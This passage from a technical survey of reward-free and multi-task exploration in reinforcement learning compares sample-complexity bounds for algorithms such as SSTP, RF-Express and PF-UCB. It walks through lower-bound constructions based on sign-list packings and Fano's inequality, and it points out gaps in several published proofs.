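(SA/ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)), times powers of log(SAH/ε)

(This is Zihan Zhang, not the Xuezhou Zhang of UCBZero.) The result assumes that transitions are stationary and that rewards are non-negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. Chen and colleagues call research on problems with these two properties "horizon-free".

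Limiting the total reward to at most 1 is less restrictive than the usual convention, which limits each reward to 1/H once rewards are divided by H. For example, it allows a game of 100 moves with a single reward of 1 for winning.

Rare states are the main difficulty. Suppose an episode has 10,000 steps, and at each step the agent has a one in 100 million chance of falling into a state that it cannot leave. This happens in about one episode in 10,000, but the agent then stays there for 5,000 steps on average, so the expected number of visits is 0.5 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the expected number is 500, but there is a 90 per cent chance of no visits. Earlier analyses need visits in proportion to the expected number, which in such cases requires a number of episodes that grows with the horizon H. But ignoring the state reduces the expected reward per episode by at most 0.0001, because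 no episode earns more than 1. Zhang, Du and Ji therefore count only a limited number of visits per episode.

### Sampling in stages

Their algorithm, SSTP (Staged Sampling + Truncated Planning), explores in K stages, where K is about log₂(2H/ε). In stage i, a state-action pair counts as unknown until it has roughly

Nᵢ = H · (S + log(1/δ)) / (2ⁱε²)

visits, apart from constants and logarithms. The agent gives itself a reward of 1 for each visit to an unknown pair, much as in R-max. It stops counting after Zᵢ such visits in an episode, where Zᵢ is H in the early stages and later falls as H/(2ⁱε), down to 1. To plan with this limit, the agent adds a counter to the state. It then explores optimistically with a variance-based bonus. The variance obstacle does not arise, because the agent has invented the reward itself and can compute the variance of its values.

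Each stage lasts about S²A/ε² episodes when δ is fixed. By its end, no policy can average more than H/2ⁱ counted visits to unknown pairs per episode. If one could, the agent, which explores nearly optimally for its invented reward, would have made more such visits than are possible before all SA pairs become known. The horizon cancels because the visits needed to make the pairs known and the visits available per episode are both proportional to H.

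The limit Zᵢ matters because the loss during exploration is proportional to the largest reward possible in an episode. If the limit were H in every stage, the same formula would give about H²S²A/ε² episodes for the last stage.

### Planning with an end state

After exploration, the pairs fall into groups according to the stage in which they became known. The planner would need a separate counter for each group to enforce the visit limits exactly, which would greatly multiply the number of states. SSTP instead adds an end state without rewards. Each visit to a pair in group i leads there with probability 1/Zᵢ, so the episode ends after Zᵢ visits on average. This lowers the value of any policy by at most on the order of K²ε.

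The planner now has the real reward, so it too can use variance-based bonuses. A policy makes at most about H/2ⁱ visits to group i, and each pair in the group has at least Nᵢ recorded visits. The variances along an episode add up to a constant, because the total reward is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error from one group is then of order

√((H/2ⁱ) · (S + log(1/δ)) / Nᵢ) = ε

The horizon cancels again. What remains of it is the number of groups and the logarithms in the confidence bounds.

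These logarithms are large in practice. The final loss is of order K²ε, so the agent has to aim for a tolerance of about ε/K², which multiplies the number of episodes by K⁴. Running K stages multiplies it by another factor of K. For H = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, K is 17 and K⁵ is about 1.4 million, well above H.

### Putting the bounds on one scale

With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound of Zhang, Du and Ji becomes H²S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen give the same translation. The table shows the leading terms on both reward scales for a fixed δ, without logarithms. For RF-UCRL and RF-Express, the rates in the third column apply only to reward functions that give at most 1/H per step.

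| Algorithm | Transitions | Total reward at most 1 | Reward at most 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-UCRL | May change with the step | H²S²A/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| RF-Express | May change with the step | HS²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| SSTP | Same at every step | S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |

On a common scale, SSTP needs 10 times fewer episodes than RF-Express when H = 10. Comparing the published formulas directly, S²A/ε² with H³S²A/ε², overstates the difference as a factor of 1,000. Zhang, Du and Ji call the change from a polynomial to a logarithmic dependence on H an exponential improvement, but the earlier algorithms solve a harder problem, in which transitions may change with the step. They acknowledge in a footnote that at least one factor of H is unavoidable in that case.

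## Why must serving every reward function cost S²?

RF-UCRL, RF-Express and SSTP need a number of episodes proportional to S², while a single reward function needs only a number proportional to S. In the earlier example with a thousand equally likely next states, the empirical model can be far off for the worst reward function. But that example doesn't prove that the second factor of S is necessary, because a better method might make better use of the same data. Jin and colleagues ruled this out by proving that every method needs at least order S²AH²/ε² episodes.

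The proof starts with a tiny environment and enlarges it. The table shows how the bound grows, including in a later extension to transitions that change with the step.

| Environment | Episodes needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| One uncertain state that leads to about S others | SA/ε² |
| About S uncertain states at the bottom of a tree | S²A/ε² |
| The same, with rewards over the rest of a long episode | S²AH²/ε² |
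| The same, with a waiting state and transitions that change with the step | S²AH³/ε² |

### One uncertain state

The agent starts in a fixed state, takes one action and lands in one of 2n final states, which it cannot leave. Each action has a list v of 2n signs, half of them +1 and half −1, and leads to final state s with probability

(1 + η·v(s)) / 2n

where η is a small number. All final states are therefore almost equally likely. The agent knows everything about this environment except which list belongs to which action. Only the final states give rewards, so a reward function is a list of 2n numbers between 0 and 1.

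In most lower bounds for a single reward, the factor of S comes from having to learn the transitions from about S states. Here the agent has to learn the transitions from only one state, and the factor comes from the number of possible next states.

To serve a single reward function, the agent only needs to learn which action has the highest average reward, but to serve every reward function, it needs to learn nearly all the signs. To prove this, Jin and colleagues recover the signs from the agent's policies, because the agent doesn't have to return an estimate of the transition probabilities.

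### Reading the signs from a policy

With n = 2 there are four final states, and with η = 0.2 every probability is 0.3 or 0.2. Suppose the action "right" has the signs + − − +, and the action "left" has either + + − − or + − + −. The table shows a reward function that distinguishes the two cases.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | |
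| Left, if its signs are + + − − | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.567 |
| Left, if its signs are + − + − | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.500 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.533 |

Going left is better in the first case and going right in the second. The wrong choice loses 0.033 in either case. A policy that loses less than half of this must choose the better action more than half of the time, so the policy shows which signs "left" has.

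The reward function in the table is

½ + ⅓·v + ⅙·v′

where v is the list being tested, + + − −, and v′ is the list of the rival action, + − − +. The term with v makes "left" attractive if the guess is right. The term with v′ gives "right" a small advantage, which decides the matter if the guess is wrong. Without it, the reward function ½ + ½·v would give both actions an average of 0.5 in the second case. The agent could then go left in both cases, and its policy would reveal nothing.

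The general proof tests every candidate list of signs for each action by pairing it with every candidate list for every other action. If the tested list is correct, its action beats all others by more than η/12, whichever rival list the reward function contains. If the tested list is wrong, its action loses to a rival by more than η/12 under the reward function that contains that rival's true list. A set of policies that each lose at most η/24 therefore reveals the signs of every action.

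### Enough lists that differ enough

This decoding works only if the candidate lists are not too similar. Jin and colleagues require any two lists to agree in 45 to 55 per cent of their places. Such a collection is called a packing, by analogy with fitting as many balls as possible into a box without overlap.

They find one by choosing lists at random. Two random lists of 2n signs usually agree in about half of their places, and the chance that they fall outside the allowed range is at most 4n·e^(−n/100). By the union bound over all pairs, a collection with M lists for each of the A actions exists if

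2·log M ≤ n/100 − log(4n) − 2·log A

For large n, log M can therefore be about n/200, so the number of candidate lists grows exponentially with the number of final states.

### Fano's inequality

How much data does it take to identify one of M candidates? Fano's inequality gives a lower limit. Suppose someone picks one of M distributions uniformly at random, and an observer tries to identify it from data. Then

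probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (D + log 2)/log M

Here D is the average KL divergence of the M possible distributions of the data from any fixed reference distribution. The quantity log M measures how much the observer has to find out, and D limits how much the observer can learn from the data. The observer can be right at least half the time only if D is at least ½·log M − log 2.

For the uncertain state, the reference is an action that leads to all 2n final states with equal probability. Each use of an action adds to D the sum, over all final states, of

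(1 + η·v(s))/2n · log(1 + η·v(s)) ≤ (η·v(s) + η²·v(s)²)/2n

because log(1 + x) is at most x. The signs add up to zero and their squares are all 1, so the sum is at most η². Using other actions adds nothing, since the proof varies the list of one action at a time. The agent may decide how often to use an action as it goes along. In that case, the expected number of uses takes the place of a fixed number.

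The agent must therefore use each action at least (½·log M − log 2)/η² times on average. With η = 0.2, this is about 69 times for a thousand candidates and 155 for a million. Because log M is proportional to n, the agent needs on the order of n/η² uses of each action and nA/η² episodes in total. The decoding works with η = 24ε, and n is about S/2, so the total is on the order of SA/ε² episodes.

The logarithm of the number of sign lists plays the same role here as the logarithm of the number of possible tallies does in RF-UCRL's threshold β(n).

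### Adding the second S and the horizon

The larger environment has n uncertain states, each with its own sign lists, at the bottom of a binary tree. These states all lead to the same 2n final states. Including the tree, there are 4n − 1 states in total, so n is about S/4. In the tree, the first action moves the agent left and every other action moves it right. The agent knows this, so it can choose which uncertain state to reach, but it passes through only one in each episode.

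Each reward function now also singles out one uncertain state, x. It gives a reward of 1 for visiting x, a test reward in each final state as before, and nothing elsewhere. The proof sets η small enough that the choice between uncertain states changes the total reward from the final states by at most 1/4. A policy that loses at most 1/4 must then visit x in at least half of its episodes and usually choose a good action there.

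The reward function may single out any of the n uncertain states, so the agent has to learn the signs at all of them. The lists are independent, so what it learns at one state doesn't help at another. The agent therefore needs n times as much exploration as it would for a single uncertain state, which gives the second factor of S.

The horizon matters because the agent stays in its final state and collects the reward there at every remaining step. If at least half of the episode remains, the loss from a poor choice at x is multiplied by at least H/2. The policy visits x with probability at least 1/2, so keeping the total loss within ε requires an average loss of at most 4ε/H per remaining step at x. Replacing ε by 4ε/H in SA/ε² multiplies the number of episodes by H²/16. With the factor of n for the uncertain states, this gives S²AH²/ε² up to a constant factor.

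### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires A ≥ 2, S ≥ C·log₂A and H ≥ C·log₂S, where C is an unspecified constant. The condition on S allows enough different sign lists, and the condition on H ensures the agent crosses the tree early in the episode. The theorem bounds the expected number of episodes in the worst environment. The bound holds even if the agent may fail half of the time, and even if its policies are random or depend on everything earlier in the episode. It also holds when transitions and rewards are the same at every step.

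The remaining condition is that ε must be at most 1/4 and at most H/48, but the proof needs a much smaller ε. η must be at most 1/(8H) to ensure that the agent visits x, while recovering the signs from policies that lose up to 4ε/H requires η to be 96ε/H. Both conditions hold only if ε is at most 1/768. With a larger ε, the signs at some other state could be worth more than the reward of 1 for visiting x, so a good policy might skip x. A larger reward for reaching x, spread over several steps, would probably extend the range of ε that the proof covers. The problem does not affect the rate as ε becomes small.

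The constant C is also large. With A = 4, the proof's random choice of lists works only if n is at least about 1,700. Since n must be a power of two, the smallest environment the proof covers has about 8,200 states. A more careful choice of lists could reduce this number, but the theorem gives no minimum number of episodes for an environment with 20 states.

### The proof needs an enormous list of rewards

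The proof uses one reward function for each combination of an uncertain state, a tested list and a rival list, for a total of n·A(A − 1)·M². This is about 10⁷⁰ for S = 65,536 and A = 4. The agent must produce good policies for all of these reward functions at once.

None of these reward functions depends on the agent's data. Even if the agent saw the whole list before exploring, it would still need order S²AH²/ε² episodes. A long enough list of fixed reward functions therefore produces the second factor of S, even without an adversary who studies the data.

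The argument fails when there are few reward functions. With ten, the agent needs to know only a few averages at each uncertain state, and most of the signs never matter. Its policies then contain too little information to identify the sign lists, so Fano's inequality gives a much weaker bound. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to small N.

### An extra factor of H when transitions change

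For transitions that may change with the step, this left a gap of a factor of H between the lower bound and RF-Express. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that many conjectured the lower bound should be higher by this factor.

Ridel and Cohen proved the conjecture by adding a waiting state, like W in the four-state environment. The agent can choose how long to stay at the top of the tree. Once it leaves, it takes a fixed number of steps to reach an uncertain state, so when it leaves determines when it arrives. The sign lists at each uncertain state now differ from step to step and are independent of each other.

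Each reward function specifies a departure step h′ of at most H/4 and an uncertain state x, and it rewards the agent as follows.

1. Before step h′, the agent receives 1 for every step it waits.
2. At step h′, it receives 1 for leaving in the direction of x.
3. It receives another 1 if it is in x at exactly the right time.
4. From then on, it receives the test reward of its final state at every step.

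An agent that leaves early gives up some of the waiting reward and arrives at x too soon. One that leaves late misses the rewards for leaving and arriving. Either way it loses at least 1, so a policy with a loss of at most 1/5 must leave at step h′ in at least four fifths of its episodes.

After a departure at step h′, the agent faces the environment of Jin and colleagues, with at least three quarters of the episode left. For each of the H/4 possible departure steps, it therefore needs order S²AH²/ε² episodes. An episode that leaves at one step provides no information about the sign lists at any other, so these numbers add up to order

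S²AH³/ε²

We can also obtain this rate by counting coins, as in the lower bound for a single reward. There, about HSA coins each needed H²/ε² tosses. In the new environment, each coin becomes a die with about S sides. The agent must learn every small bias in each die, which multiplies the number of throws per die by S.

The published conditions contain two errors. The proposition requires A to be at least C·log₂S, but H should have this lower bound instead, because the agent needs time to cross the tree. The proposition also allows two actions, but the agent needs three at the top of the tree, to wait, go left or go right. Putting the waiting state in front of the tree, as in the four-state environment, would fix the second error. The proof also relies on the theorem of Jin and colleagues, so it has the same problem with the range of ε. These problems don't change the rate for small ε.

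### An earlier proof of the same rate

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli published the same rate as Ridel and Cohen two years earlier, in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024). The 2024 paper is mainly about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and its bound for reward-free exploration is a by-product. Ridel and Cohen do not cite it, and describe their own result as the first tight lower bound for this case, to the best of their knowledge.

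Lazzati and colleagues use a similar construction, which also has a waiting state, a tree and many final states. They give each combination of uncertain state, action and step its own sign list. Their packing contains at least 2^(L/5) lists of length L, and any two of them differ in at least L/32 places.

Their bound also includes the tolerated probability of failure:

(H³SA/ε²) · (S + log(1/δ))

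It combines two lower bounds. The S term comes from the construction just described, and the log(1/δ) term comes from the single-reward bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues. A method that works for every reward function must satisfy both, so it needs at least the larger of the two, which is at least half their sum. Before 2024, the same combination gave only S/H in place of S, because the bound of Jin and colleagues is smaller by a factor of H.

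### Which upper bounds are optimal?

For non-stationary transitions, RF-Express matches the lower bound in S, A, H, ε and δ up to logarithmic factors, so no method that serves every reward function can have a better worst-case rate.

For stationary transitions, SSTP matches the lower bound of S²AH²/ε² up to logarithms.

The table compares the leading terms for a fixed δ, with rewards of up to 1 per step. The row for UCBZero assumes that its theorem is correct.

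| Method | Transitions | Leading term | Excess over the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBZero with the grid | May change with the step | H⁶S²A²/ε² | H³A |
| Jin and colleagues | May change with the step | H⁵S²A/ε² | H² |
| RF-UCRL | May change with the step | H⁴S²A/ε² | H |
| RF-Express | May change with the step | H³S²A/ε² | None |
| RF-UCRL with pooled visits | Same at every step | H³S²A/ε² | H |
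| SSTP | Same at every step | H²S²A/ε² | None |

When Jin and colleagues called their own algorithm nearly optimal, they were referring to S, A and ε, not to H.

Optimality here concerns only how the number of episodes grows, not the constant factors. For large S, the argument of Jin and colleagues gives a lower bound of about S²AH²/ε² divided by 59 million, while the inequalities behind RF-Express give an upper bound with a constant of about 1.8 million, before logarithms. Two methods with the same optimal rate could therefore need very different numbers of episodes in practice.

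## What is the least cost when the reward functions are few or structured?

The lower bound of order S²AH²/ε² relies on a list of reward functions whose length grows exponentially with S. Practical lists are much shorter, and for N reward functions the upper bounds grow with S·log N instead of S². Whether the log N factor is necessary depends on whether the agent receives reward samples or the reward functions themselves after exploration.

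### With sampled rewards, enough tasks defeat any data set

Zhang and colleagues use a single choice between two actions to quantify the risk of misleading samples. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.1. In one task, action 2 never gives a reward. In all the other tasks, action 2 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5.

If the agent explores for K episodes, then in each coin-flip task all samples for action 2 are 0 with probability at least 1/2ᴷ. If there are about 0.7 · 2ᴷ such tasks, then with probability at least 1/2, at least one of them produces the same data as the task in which action 2 is worthless. For K = 10, a list of 711 tasks is enough.

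The agent has to treat these two tasks alike. Always taking action 1 loses 0.4 in the coin-flip task, and always taking action 2 loses 0.1 in the other. The best compromise is to take action 1 a fifth of the time, which loses 0.08 in each. So no method can guarantee a loss below 0.08 for every N after a fixed number of episodes. The number of episodes has to grow at least in proportion to log N.

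### The published rate

Zhang and colleagues state a stronger bound for the task-agnostic setting, of order

log N · H²SA/ε²

In their environment, the agent already knows the transitions. Every action leads to each of the S states with probability 1/S, so an action affects only the immediate reward. The problem then splits into SH separate bandits (problems with a single decision), one for each state and step. In each bandit, most actions give a reward with probability 1/2, and the agent has to find one that does slightly better.

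For a single bandit, the number of samples must grow with log N, because the agent must reduce its failure probability on each task by a factor of about N. The union bound gives a factor of N, and it is almost exact here because the samples for different tasks are independent, so failures rarely coincide. To succeed on all 1,000 tasks with probability 0.95, the agent can fail on each with probability at most 0.0000513, compared with 0.00005 under the union bound.

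A policy visits each state with probability 1/S at each step, so its total loss is the sum of its losses in the SH bandits, divided by S. Zhang and colleagues spread the tolerated loss evenly, allowing ε/H in each bandit, and require the agent to meet this limit in every bandit for all N tasks. That takes on the order of log N · AH²/ε² visits per bandit. There are SH bandits and each episode makes H visits, which gives the stated rate.

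### Errors in separate bandits average out

The last step of this proof requires the agent to have a small loss in every bandit, but the guarantee limits only the total loss on each task. An agent can have bad luck in a few bandits and still do well on the task as a whole.

Take S = 20 and H = 10, which makes 200 bandits. Suppose choosing wrongly in every bandit would lower the agent's value by 4ε, so the agent fails on a task only if it chooses wrongly in more than 50. If it errs in each bandit with probability 0.1, it makes 20 mistakes on average. Because the mistakes are independent, the probability of more than 50 is below one in 100 million. The agent can therefore use the same data for a million tasks and succeed on all of them with probability above 99 per cent. The published argument would require it to make no mistake in any of the 200 bandits on any of the million tasks.

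By Hoeffding's inequality, order H²SA/ε² + HA·log N/ε² episodes are enough in this environment, up to a factor of log A. The log N term has no factor of S, so this environment cannot be used to prove the stated rate.

A different environment restores the factor of S. Let the agent choose one of about S/2 states through a known tree and stay there for the rest of the episode, taking one action per step. The rewards are the same at every step, and each task pays off in only one of these states. A slightly inferior action now costs the agent at every remaining step, and good luck elsewhere cannot make up for it. To keep the loss below ε, the agent must detect differences of order ε/H, which takes order H²·log N/ε² samples for each state and action. An episode provides at most H samples, all from one state, so the agent needs at least order

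log N · HSA/ε²

episodes. This holds for any N, but it is a factor of H below the published rate. The case of fully known rewards supplies the missing factor for lists that are not too long.

### Reward functions known in full

None of these arguments applies when the agent receives the whole reward function. If it also knows the transitions, it can compute the optimal policy without exploring, so any lower bound for this case has to come from unknown transitions.

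Jin and colleagues left open whether their bound extends to a smaller number of reward functions fixed in advance, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a lower bound that depends on N exists in this setting. Such a bound follows from the proof of Jin and colleagues, although they do not state it. The derivation below uses their construction, but its result is not a published theorem.

In that construction, the agent must identify the sign list of each action at each of n uncertain states, choosing among M candidate lists. The original proof makes M as large as the number of final states allows. We can choose a smaller M instead. The proof uses n·A(A − 1)·M² reward functions, so a list of N reward functions allows

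log M = ½ · log(N / (nA(A − 1)))

Fano's inequality still requires at least (½·log M − log 2)/η² uses of each action at each uncertain state, with η = 96ε/H. Summing over the nA state-action pairs, with n of order S, gives a lower bound of order H²SA·log(N/(SA²))/ε² episodes. If N is at least S²A⁴, then log(N/(SA²)) is at least half of log N.

The sign lists also have to differ enough from each other, which takes a number of final states proportional to log M. These run out when log N reaches about S/400. From then on, extra reward functions add nothing, and the bound stays at the level that Jin and colleagues proved. Up to constant factors, the result is

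H²SA · min{log N, S}/ε²

For example, let S = 65,536 and A = 4. A trillion reward functions allow about 2,250 candidate lists per action, which take up about 5,500 final states. The agent must then use each action at least 3.2/η² times at each uncertain state, compared with 37/η² for the original 10⁷⁰ reward functions.

The derivation has several conditions:

- The agent must succeed on all N reward functions at once with probability at least 1/2. If δ applied to each function separately, N would not matter, since a method that works for any one function fixed in advance would meet the requirement for each of them.
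- N must be at least of order S²A⁴. For shorter lists, the single-reward bound of Dann and Brunskill still gives H²SA/ε². The missing log N is then at most a logarithm of S and A, which most papers in this field leave out anyway.
- The conditions of the original proof on S, H and ε remain.

The bound also applies when the agent sees only sampled rewards, because that setting is harder. It therefore confirms the rate of Zhang and colleagues for N between about S²A⁴ and e^(S/400), with a different proof. For longer lists, the tree environment above still gives a bound of log N · HSA/ε².

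If the transitions may change with the step, Ridel and Cohen's waiting state raises the lower bound by a factor of H, to H³SA·min{log N, S}/ε². The list of reward functions must then be about H/4 times as long, because each departure step needs its own reward functions. When log N is below S, this bound is smaller than VI-Zero's leading term by a factor of H.

### Rewards built from a few objectives

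An infinite set of reward functions can require less exploration than the set of all reward functions. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d objectives. Their example is a self-driving car whose passengers differ in how much they value a smooth ride and fast acceleration. The objectives are known, but the agent learns the weights only after exploration, so the guarantee must cover every choice of weights.

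For stationary transitions, they prove that the number of episodes needed is at most of order

min{d, S} · H³SA/ε²

for small ε, and that every method needs at least order

min{d, S} · H²SA/ε²

There are infinitely many possible weightings, but only their dimension d appears in the bounds. With few objectives, the sample complexity is close to linear in S. When d reaches S, the lower bound matches that of Jin and colleagues.

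In the four-state environment, suppose one objective rewards state G and the other rewards state B, with weights w and 1 − w. Going right at step 3 is worth 0.6 + 0.8w, and every other choice in C is worth 1, so the agent should go right at step 3 if w is above 0.5 and choose something else if w is below 0.5. The agent only needs to learn that going right at step 3 favours G to know what to do for every weighting.

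### A grid over the weights

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, PF-UCB, explores much like VI-Zero, with all weights set to zero. Apart from constants and logarithms, its exploration bonus is

√(min{d, S} · H²/n) + H²S/n

After exploration, the agent receives the weights. It then computes one optimistic policy for each stage of the data, using only the part of the bonus that shrinks as 1/√n, and returns one of these policies at random.

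The factor min{d, S} also comes from a covering argument. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to d for a grid over the weights and to S for a grid over lists of next-state values. The proof uses the smaller grid.

Suppose H = 10, S = 20 and d = 3, and we want each optimal value accurate to within 0.001. Dividing the range of each weight into 30,000 segments is enough, because errors of 1/30,000 in all three weights change the total reward by at most 0.001. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about 31, compared with 184 for the grid over next-state values at the same accuracy. The infinite set of weightings therefore counts as much in the union bound as a list of about 27 trillion reward functions.

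PF-UCB also works for a list of N reward functions, with log N replacing min{d, S} in the bound. For transitions that may change with the step, this gives log N · H⁴SA/ε², the same leading term as VI-Zero. Wu and colleagues point out the first of the two gaps in UCBZero's proof, the misuse of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, and suggest the repair that requires more exploration, which uses a grid over value functions.

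### Is the factor d necessary?

The lower bound adapts the construction of Jin and colleagues to use d final states. Each final state has its own objective, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weights can then produce any reward function on the final states, and the agent has to learn a list of d signs for each action.

This argument works only if the weights do not have to sum to 1. Wu and colleagues define them as summing to 1, but the reward functions of Jin and colleagues average about 1/2 over the final states, so their weights sum to about d/2. If the weights summed to 1, the values of two actions at an uncertain state would differ by at most 2η/d, and the argument would no longer give a factor of d. Wu and colleagues note that their results extend to weights each bounded by a constant. With weights bounded this way, both bounds make sense as long as the combined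 reward stays between 0 and 1. For weights that sum to 1, the proof does not settle whether the cost has to grow with d.

The proof also needs rewards that single out each of the n uncertain states, so that the agent has to learn about all of them. Using one objective per state would make d at least n. Wu and colleagues avoid this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a number of objectives proportional to log n is enough to give a reward close to 1 in the chosen state and close to 0 in the others. The constant in their version is so large that it uses fewer than n objectives only when n is more than about 690,000. It would be simpler to reward turns in the tree, with two objectives per level, one for turning left and one for turning right. This takes 28 objectives for 16,384 uncertain states.

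The two bounds still differ by a factor of H. PF-UCB explores without access to the weights, so it cannot use a variance-based bonus. Wu and colleagues also study an online version, in which an adversary announces new weights before every episode and the agent tries to maximize its total reward. There the agent can compute the relevant variances. Its cumulative loss over K episodes is of order √(min{d, S} · H²SAK) for large K, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

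### When is it better to prepare for every reward function?

An agent with N tasks can run a single-reward method N times, explore once for those N tasks, or explore once for all possible reward functions. Which option requires the least exploration depends on N, and the value of N at which the best option changes varies widely between comparisons.

According to Steier, reward-free exploration needs less data than separate runs once N exceeds S, which is 20 in the running example. But the agent can also explore once for the whole list of N reward functions. If the only difference were a factor of log N for the list and S for reward-free exploration, exploring for the list would need less data until N reached about 485 million.

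The optimistic methods also differ in their horizon factors. The leading terms of VI-Zero and RF-Express are equal when log N = S/H. In the example S/H is 2, so they are equal at about seven tasks. This comparison leaves out other logarithms and low-order terms, which matter a lot here. With those included and all constants set to 1, VI-Zero's formula reaches RF-UCRL's 35 billion episodes at about 32,000 tasks.

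| Comparison | Turning point | Tasks, for S = 20 and H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs against reward-free exploration | N = S | 20 |
| Factor log N against factor S, all else equal | log N = S | 485 million |
| Leading terms of VI-Zero and RF-Express | log N = S/H | 7 |
| Full formulas of VI-Zero and RF-UCRL, ε = 0.1 | Depends on ε and δ | 32,000 |

A method with the best possible horizon factor could therefore achieve the figure of 485 million, but VI-Zero does not. The horizon matters too when there are d objectives, because PF-UCB has a smaller leading term than SSTP, the best reward-free method for stationary transitions, only if dH is less than S. With three objectives and H = 10, that requires more than 30 states.

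### When the best action is clearly best

All the bounds so far grow as 1/ε², because in the worst case the best action is only slightly better than the next. An action's gap is how far its optimal action-value falls below the highest one in the same state and step. In *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration*, Wu and colleagues exclude the worst case by assuming that the agent is given a positive number ρ, and that every non-zero gap is at least ρ for every reward function it might receive. In the four-state environment with a reward in G, the smallest non-zero gap is 0.4.

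Wu and colleagues illustrate the assumption with the game of Go, which has Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring rules. An agent might explore without knowing which rules will apply. If winning gives a reward of 1 and the opponent is predictable, a losing move reduces the expected reward by about 1 under any of them.

Their algorithm, UCB-Clip, removes the main part of the bonus once it falls below ρ/(2H). This takes about 32H⁴/ρ² visits, times a logarithm. By then the agent has enough data to separate good actions from bad ones in that state, and more visits would be wasted. For a reward function fixed in advance and stationary transitions, the number of episodes is of order

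H³SA/(ρε) + H⁴S²A/ε

apart from logarithms. With N reward functions, N enters only through those logarithms, again by a union bound. A guarantee for all reward functions with gaps of at least ρ costs another factor of S.

For small ε, this is a large improvement over 1/ε², but the second term can offset much of it. With S = 20, A = 4, H = 10, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 800 million, a hundredth of the 80 billion that H³SA/ε² gives. The second term is 16 billion, so the total is smaller by only a factor of about five. The first term exceeds the second only when ρ is below 1/(HS), which is 0.005 here.

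Wu and colleagues show that the number of episodes must still depend on ε under a known gap when some states are hard to reach, even though an agent that has identified every best action loses nothing. Suppose the agent can reach an important state with probability at most ε/ρ, and a wrong action there loses about ρ in reward. Ignoring the state then reduces the expected reward by about ε, so the agent has to learn the right action. This takes order 1/ρ² visits, and each visit takes ρ/ε episodes on average, for a total of order 1/(ρε) episodes. The full lower bound is H²SA/(ρε), a factor of H below the first term of the upper bound. With a simulator that can sample any state and action directly, order H⁴SA/ρ² samples are enough to find an exactly optimal policy, regardless of ε.

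A single difficult reward function in a list removes much of the benefit for the whole list. If the agent may receive either a reward function with large gaps or one with small gaps, it has to explore enough for the one with small gaps.

Weighted objectives are even less suited to this assumption. In the four-state environment with weights w and 1 − w on G and B, the gap at step 3 is |0.8w − 0.4|, which approaches 0 as w approaches 0.5, so no positive ρ covers all the weightings. The same happens whenever the weights can vary continuously and the best action changes as they do. A known gap can therefore help with a short list of clearly different tasks, but not with the continuous range of preferences that PF-UCB covers.

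## Is optimism better than designing an exploration policy directly?

When transitions may change with the step, VI-Zero needs about H times as many episodes for N reward functions as the lower bound. Two methods remove this factor for small ε. They use a first batch of episodes to find a policy that covers the whole environment, then run that fixed policy to collect the data for planning. An optimistic agent such as RF-UCRL instead revises its policy after every episode and plans from all the data it has recorded.

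### One search for every state and step

The exploration method of Jin and colleagues already separates finding policies from collecting data. For each state s and step h, the agent sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, so the best policy is the one most likely to get there. To find it, the agent runs EULER, an optimistic single-reward algorithm that Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019. The agent keeps every policy that EULER plays, but changes each one to choose a random action in s at step h. After all SH runs, it collects data by running a randomly chosen stored policy in each episode.

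Let δₕ(s) again be the highest probability that any policy reaches s at step h. With enough episodes, EULER's policies reach s at step h with probability at least δₕ(s)/2 on average. The agent picks uniformly among SH runs and among A actions, so it takes each action in s at step h with probability at least δₕ(s)/(2SAH). Any other policy takes that action there at most 2SAH times as often.

EULER would need too many episodes for states that are almost unreachable, so Jin and colleagues call a state significant at step h if δₕ(s) is at least some threshold θ, and ignore the others. A policy reaches each ignored state with probability below θ and loses at most H there, so the total loss from ignoring these states is at most SH²θ. Setting θ = ε/(2SH²) limits this loss to ε/2. With S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 1 in 40,000.

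EULER suits this task because its loss bound shrinks with the optimal value, which here is δₕ(s). One run takes on the order of S²AH⁴/θ episodes, so the SH runs together take on the order of S⁴AH⁷/ε, which is the source of the low-order term in their bound. With a loss bound that ignored the optimal value, the number of episodes per run would be proportional to 1/θ² instead of 1/θ, and the search would take on the order of S⁴AH⁶/ε² episodes.

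### The coverage inequality

Separate searches do not show how best to divide the episodes among the states. The two later methods look for a single policy, or mixture of policies, with the best overall coverage. Write μₕ(s,a) for the probability that a policy is in s and takes a at step h. The ideal covering policy maximises

Σ log μₕ(s,a), summed over all states, actions and steps

Combinations that no policy can reach are left out. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches 0, so the maximiser gives every remaining combination a positive probability. The negative logarithm is called a log barrier.

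Let μ* be the probabilities under the ideal policy, and μ^π those under any other policy π. Suppose the agent plays π in a small fraction t of episodes and the ideal policy in the rest. The sum of logarithms then changes by about

t · Σ [μₕ^π(s,a) − μₕ*(s,a)] / μₕ*(s,a)

This change cannot be positive, because μ* already gives the largest sum. Every term μ*/μ* equals 1 and there are at most SAH of them, so

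Σ μₕ^π(s,a) / μₕ*(s,a) ≤ SAH, for every policy π

Li and colleagues trace this coverage inequality to a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960.

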